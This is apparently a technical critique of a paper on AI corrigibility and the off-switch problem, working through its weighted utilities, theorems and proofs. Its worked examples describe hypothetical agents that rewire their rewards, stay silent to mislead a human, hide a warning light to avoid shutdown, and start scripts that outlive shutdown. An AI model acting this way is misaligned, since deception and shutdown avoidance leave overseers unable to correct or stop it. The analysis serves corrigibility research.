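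According to Proposition 1, no single reward function, maximised as a discounted sum, satisfies D1 to D5 across this whole class. In a January 2026 talk, Nayebi described this result as basically a formal version of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI makes paperclips at the expense of human safety.

The proof has three parts. First, OFF is worth 0, so an agent that expects a positive reward from continuing does not choose it. Second, REWIRE is worth r̄/(1 − γ), which is more than any sequence of genuine rewards. For example, if r̄ = 3, γ = 0.9 and the largest genuine reward is 1, then rewiring is worth 30 and no other plan is worth more than 10. Third, Nayebi adds a state with a reward of r̄/2 that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state, so that the optimal policy leads there.

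The proof depends almost entirely on REWIRE. Its first part involves no human and no button, and an agent that declines to switch itself off has not stopped anyone else from doing so. D3 even requires that the agent have no incentive to shut itself down. The third part conflicts with the second, because an agent that can rewire its rewards gets r̄ at once and need not go through a catastrophe for r̄/2.

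The second part depends on how the agent counts rewritten rewards. An agent that judged the future by its current reward function would gain nothing from REWIRE. A penalty that arrived before the rewrite took effect could also deter the agent. With a penalty of 25 in the example above, rewiring would be worth −25 + 0.9 × 30 = 2. Hudson's transformed agent falls outside the class because its discount factor is 0.

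Nayebi's own agent also maximises a single number, a weighted sum of five utilities. Nayebi argues that it avoids the impossibility result because the weights make the safety utilities dominate the task. But Proposition 1 also covers weighted sums. By the same calculation, the agent would replace its whole sum with a constant more than twice as large if it could. One of the suggested safety terms penalises changes to the agent's values, but rewiring would overwrite that term too. The agent is protected only because Nayebi hard-codes its values and leaves REWIRE out of the game.

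### Five utilities and their weights

The one-round model is Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game with one addition, a message from the agent to the human. The agent maximises

U_A = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

where the weights α₁ to α₅ are positive and decrease from first to last. The utilities are:

- U₁, deference: +1 if the agent waits, −1 if it acts alone or switches itself off.
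- U₂, switch access: minus the change in the probability that the switch works, compared with doing nothing.
- U₃, truthfulness: +1 if every sentence in the agent's messages is true, −1 if any is false.
- U₄, low impact: minus the average change in a set of auxiliary rewards, compared with doing nothing.
- U₅, task: the human's payoff, which lies between −B and B.

U₄ adapts attainable utility preservation to hidden states. For k auxiliary rewards uᵢ, each between 0 and 1,

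U₄ = −(1/k) Σ |E[uᵢ | b∅] − E[uᵢ | b′]|

Here b′ is the agent's belief about the next state after its action and the human's answer, and b∅ is the belief it would have if it had done nothing. The original penalty compares the long-run values an agent could attain, whereas this one scores the next state directly. One auxiliary reward Nayebi suggests is based on whether anyone could still switch the agent off within one step.

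The weights must also satisfy three conditions:

- W1: α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W2: α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- W3: α₄ > 2Bα₅/|c|

where c is the smallest non-zero impact penalty, the value of U₄ closest to zero. If penalties can be very small, α₄ has to be very large, so Nayebi suggests rounding them up to multiples of a fixed amount or ignoring impacts below a threshold.

By Theorem 1, every optimal policy then waits, leaves the switch working, says only true things and has zero impact. It also has the highest task utility of any policy that does all this.

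The proof repeatedly replaces a bad choice with a better one. If the agent waits instead of acting alone, it gains 2α₁ from U₁. At worst it loses 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ from the utilities for truthfulness, impact and the task. W1 makes the gain larger than the loss, by a margin of

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅

Similar steps for lies and for impact give the margins Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ and Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅.

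The File Deletion Game has payoffs between −5 and 5, so B = 5. Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, one for a working switch and one for the files still existing, so that deleting the files gives U₄ = −0.5. With c = −0.5, the weights 60, 40, 30, 24 and 1 satisfy all the conditions, and the margins are 26, 26 and 2.

In Garber and colleagues' game, an agent with legacy code bypasses the human because running the code has an expected payoff of 1, compared with −0.5 for waiting in silence. With the five ranked objectives, the agent would lose 120 from U₁ alone by bypassing her, so it waits. It does so regardless of what either player can see or how badly the human decides, because U₁ rewards the agent for waiting, whatever the results.

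Nayebi obtains two of the other desiderata mostly by assumption. D1 holds because, under the rules, a refusal switches the agent off. For D2, Nayebi assumes that waiting never affects the switch, which excludes cases where the agent asks for approval of an action that would break the switch. The same assumption is why α₂ does not appear in W1 to W3.

### Uncertain statements and silence

U₃ compares a message with the true state of the world, which the agent cannot see. A designer can compute this score in a simulation, or check some messages later, once the facts are known. Nayebi originally suggested estimating it for language models with tests of factual accuracy such as TruthfulQA, but these tests cannot show whether a particular user's machine has a fault.

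The hidden state also causes an error in the proof of Theorem 1. To show that an optimal agent never says anything false, the proof replaces every false message with a true one or with silence and keeps all the true messages. But the agent chooses its messages based on its observations, so it can't make these replacements unless it knows which messages are false.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure that a machine is sound. Running it is worth 5 if that is right and −5 if it is wrong, and the human approves only if the agent tells her that the machine is sound. With the weights above, and no impact on the auxiliary rewards, silence scores 60 + 30 = 90. Telling her that the machine is sound scores

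60 + 30 × (0.99 − 0.01) + (0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 5) = 94.3

The optimal agent therefore makes the statement, which is false one time in a hundred. With a larger α₃, the agent would still make such statements, but only at a lower error rate. The agent could avoid the risk by reporting its sensor readings, but that helps only if the human understands them.

A strict ranking would prevent this trade, because the task would matter only when the options tied on expected truthfulness. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems need strictly ranked utilities for the shutdown problem. They give up the Archimedean condition of expected utility theory, which Nayebi's weighted sum keeps. This condition implies that a large enough chance of a lesser good can always compensate for a small enough chance of losing a greater one.

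Silence always scores +1 for truthfulness, since an empty message contains no false sentences. In the File Deletion Game, the agent can therefore withhold what the human needs to know without losing any of its truthfulness score. If it tells her that the code is legacy, she approves on version 1.0, where the code works. If it says nothing, she approves on version 2.0, where the code fails harmlessly. The table gives the expected weighted scores when the agent has legacy code.

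| | Runs the code without asking | Waits and says "legacy" | Waits and says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | −60 | 60 | 60 |
| Switch access | −40 | 0 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Low impact | −18 | −6 | 0 |
| Task | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −87 | 85.5 | 89.5 |

The agent stays silent so that the human approves the code only in cases where it will fail. It does this because deleting the files counts as an impact, even though she asked the agent to delete them.

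In reply to the general worry about misleading truths, Nayebi says that U₄ blocks them when they lead towards irreversible outcomes. In this example, however, U₄ makes the agent mislead her, because the outcome she wants is irreversible. If U₄ ignored impacts of up to 0.5, telling her would score 91.5, which would solve the problem here. But the agent could then cause any other change of the same size without a penalty from U₄.

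The example also contradicts Theorem 1's claim that the optimal policy has zero impact. If the code is modern, the human approves it on version 2.0 whether the agent identifies the code or says nothing, and the files disappear. The proof assumes that some truthful message always leads to zero impact, which is often false when the task is to change something.

### A baseline that moves with the world

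In the first version of *Core Safety Values*, the imagined no-op leaves the state as it is, so b∅ is the agent's current belief. This baseline penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them, as in the example of sushi on a conveyor belt.

The revised version corrects this by changing the baseline to what would happen in one step if the agent did nothing while the human and the rest of the world carried on. Nayebi suggests that separate monitors could estimate this baseline. They would have to predict how the human reacts to an idle agent, and that reaction made a large difference in the ten-step job.

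As a side effect, the correction can penalise the agent for keeping the off switch working. U₂ penalises any difference from the baseline, whether the switch becomes less likely to work or more likely. Suppose a corroded wire will disable the switch during the next step unless the agent replaces it. With the old baseline, the agent would lose 40 by letting the switch fail. The new baseline includes the failure, so the agent loses nothing if the switch fails and 40 if it replaces the wire, even if the human approves the repair.

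Under either version, the agent loses 40 by repairing a switch that is already broken. Nayebi intends U₂ to preserve access to shutdown without maximising it, so that the agent does not accumulate options. But Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair its safety measures or at least report that they are broken, whereas in this model an agent that says nothing about a broken switch still counts as truthful.

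### Many rounds, new agents and a control meter

The many-step game repeats the one-round game up to T times. In each round the agent can switch itself off, carry out an action, or propose an action and wait for approval. One action, spawn, starts a new agent, and the hidden state includes a list of all running agents.

Nayebi also adds a control meter L, which starts at 0 and measures how much control the human has lost:

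L_{t+1} = min{1, L_t + η(a_t) + ξ_t}

The designer chooses η(a), a number between 0 and 1 that represents the risk of action a, and ξ_t is random noise with an average of zero. A policy is corrigible if it meets four conditions in every round before shutdown:

- C1: If either player chooses OFF, the agent shuts down permanently.
- C2: The agent never disables, hides or presses the switch, and its move never raises the expected value of L above what a no-op would give.
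- C3: Every agent it creates also meets C1 to C3.
- C4: Subject to these conditions, it maximises the task utility.

C1 is again built into the rules of the game. C3 corresponds to D4, and Theorem 3 guarantees it by defining spawn so that every new agent inherits the same five utilities. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the agent has a reason to build obedient successors. It also doesn't cover programs the agent starts in other ways. In the ten-step job, for example, the agent could get the human's approval to run an ordinary file-writing command that creates a script to keep the machine running after a shutdown.

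The control meter makes C2 almost impossible to meet. A no-op has η = 0, and no action has a negative η. Any action with even a small risk therefore raises expected L above the no-op's, unless L has already reached its limit. Approval doesn't change this, because the meter counts approved actions too. An agent that meets C2 can take only actions to which the designer has assigned zero risk.

The agent's utilities don't make it follow this rule, because Nayebi specifies that L is not part of its reward. Nayebi still claims in Theorem 3 that L stays under control as long as the agent has no lapses, where a lapse means acting without approval, switching itself off, lying or having an impact. The proof only assumes that an agent without lapses also meets C2. But suppose the agent proposes ten actions with η = 0.1, the human approves each one, and none of them affects the auxiliary rewards. The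 agent then has no lapses, but without noise L still reaches 1.

Even if the agent met C2, the theorem would guarantee little. It bounds the probability that L ever exceeds a level λ by exp(−λ²/2T). For T = 10 rounds and λ = 0.9, the bound is 0.96, which permits an almost complete loss of control in up to 96% of runs.

### A discount factor below one eleventh

Over many rounds, the agent maximises the discounted sum of its weighted totals. A lapse in one round might therefore be worthwhile if it brought large rewards later. To exclude this, Theorem 3 requires each of the margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ to exceed

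ε₀ = 2B_max × γ/(1 − γ)

where B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ is the largest possible size of the total in one round, and ε₀ is an upper limit on how much a single choice can change all later rewards.

This condition restricts γ severely. The third margin, |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, is less than α₄, because |c| is at most 1. B_max is more than 4α₄, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. The condition on Δ₃ therefore implies

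α₄ > 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ)

which holds only if γ is below 1/9. The condition on Δ₁ makes α₁ larger still, close to 2α₄ when γ is near its limit. B_max is then at least about 5α₄, and the limit falls to 1/11.

Nayebi gives a much higher limit, 1/3 when c = −1, and reaches it by raising α₄ until Δ₃ is large enough. But the weights must stay in order, so raising α₄ that far also forces up α₁, α₂ and α₃, which increases B_max. For higher values of γ, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards (capping them at a maximum). Clipping the total would also reduce the margins, which come from the differences between good and bad choices.

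An agent with γ = 1/11 weights a reward two steps away at less than 1% of an immediate one. In the ten-step job, an ordinary reward maximiser already leaves the button alone when γ is below about 0.79. The theorem therefore covers only agents so short-sighted that they would have little reason to resist shutdown anyway. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. The five utilities could still work at a higher γ, but Nayebi's proof does not establish that.

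Even within this limit, the agent has an incentive to avoid shutdown, because it collects α₁ in every round it waits and cannot once it is off. Suppose γ = 0.05, c = −1 and B = 5, and the weights are 1,900, 1,020, 1,010, 1,000 and 1. These values satisfy all the conditions of Theorem 3. Suppose also that in the ten-step job the agent sees the warning light, but the human sees neither the light nor the fault. Assume the auxiliary rewards concern only the switch and the agent's own values, so neither running the machine nor shutting down counts as an impact.

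When the light is on, the machine is probably faulty, and each step of running it is worth −1.32 to the human on average. If the agent reports the light, she refuses and the agent stays off. If the agent says nothing, she expects 0.1 from the step and approves. The agent then gets to wait again in the next round, which is worth 0.05 × 1,900 = 95 to it now, so it doesn't report the light. This involves no lapse, so it doesn't contradict the theorem, but the agent is withholding information to prevent a shutdown, contrary to D2.

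### When the agent learns its utilities

Designers would have to train a model to estimate the five utilities, and the agent would plan imperfectly. For a single round, Theorem 2 limits the probability of a lapse to

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where ε_model is the largest error in the learned total over all possible histories, and ε_ctrl is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best policy under the true total.

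The abstract describes the guarantee in terms of mean-squared error, which is a weaker requirement than the theorem's. A model can have a tiny average error and still be badly wrong in a rare situation, such as when somebody needs to stop the agent. ε_ctrl already includes the effect of modelling errors, because it measures performance under the true total. If an agent plans perfectly with a model whose error is at most ε_model, then ε_ctrl is at most 2ε_model and the second term is unnecessary.

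This improvement makes the limit stricter, but the model still has to be very accurate. With the weights 60, 40, 30, 24 and 1, the sum of the inverse margins is 0.577. If the model's estimate of U₁ is wrong by up to 0.01 and everything else is exact, the total can be off by 0.6. The limit on the probability of a lapse is then 0.577 × 1.2 = 0.69. The smallest margin, Δ₃ = 2, accounts for most of the limit, and a designer could reduce it by widening the gaps between the weights.

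For many rounds, Theorem 3 replaces each Δ in the formula with Δ − ε₀, divides the modelling error by 1 − γ and multiplies the result by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1)

Late lapses hardly affect a heavily discounted total, so a nearly optimal policy may still produce many of them. For ten rounds and any γ below 1/11, this factor is more than 2.5 billion. Unless the errors are almost zero, the bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

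The proof also contains a smaller, easily repaired mistake. It counts the possible effects of a correction on later rounds against the agent even when there was no lapse to correct. Those effects can arise only after a lapse, and counting them only then gives the stated formula.

Theorem 3 also guarantees that the human does at least as well as she would have done by shutting the agent down immediately. Let g be the lowest expected task utility in any round without a lapse. Nayebi notes that the guarantee is nontrivial only if g is at least B. But no task utility can exceed B, so g must equal B, and every such round must give the human the highest possible payoff. Even then, the formula allows no error.

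Suppose B = 5, γ = 0.05, there are ten rounds and no errors, and every round is worth at least 1 to the human. The theorem's lower bound on her gain over immediate shutdown is then (1 − 5) × 1.05 = −4.2, which guarantees only that she loses no more than 4.2. The bound is this low because the proof allows for shutdown being worth 5 per round. If shutdown is worth 0, she gains at least 1.05. A better theorem would compare each round with the actual value of shutdown, as Carey and Everitt do for a single request.

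### Checking an agent that someone has hacked

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, so Nayebi asks whether anyone could tell if an arbitrary agent will ever violate C1 to C4. Proposition 4 shows that no program can answer this correctly for every agent and environment.

The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program P, whether P eventually stops. Given any P, one can build an agent that runs P internally, idles while P runs, and does something forbidden if P stops. A perfect safety checker would therefore solve the halting problem.

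The result concerns a checker that works for all agents without any time limit. Designers may still be able to prove that one particular agent is safe, or to use only agents simple enough to check, but Nayebi considers such restrictions unlikely in practice.

Nayebi also extends the proposition to checkers that can consult existing methods for overseeing AI systems, such as debates between two of them. The extension mistakenly places the set of agents that *eventually misbehave* in the class of problems where the proof puts the set of agents that *never do*. Running a misbehaving agent for long enough will reveal its misbehavior, but no finite test can confirm that an agent will never misbehave. The slip does not affect the conclusion that the problem is undecidable.

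The problem becomes decidable in principle when the number of steps H is fixed, because a checker can try every possible run. Nayebi's Proposition 5 makes the stronger claim that a randomised program can determine in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within H steps is exactly zero. The program simulates the agent many times, adds noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the average is below 1/4.

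This test cannot support the claim. If an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, the average will usually be about 0.1, and the program will classify the agent as safe. No other efficient program is likely to succeed. Consider an agent that assigns random truth values to the variables of a logical formula and misbehaves if they make the formula true. The probability of misbehaviour is zero exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. Finding out whether such an assignment exists is a standard NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient program solves it, with or without randomness. The claim does hold for deterministic agents and environments, because a single run shows whether the agent misbehaves.

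Nayebi adds that a company could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its agent is safe without revealing the agent's weights. In Nayebi's proof, however, the company sends nothing and the verifier runs the whole test alone, so the verifier must already have the agent.

Repeated audits, which Nayebi recommends, can still provide statistical evidence. If an agent behaves well in 3,000 independent runs of H steps and the auditor adds no noise, the auditor can be 95% confident that the probability of a violation within H steps is below about 0.1%. A hacked agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave would pass every run.
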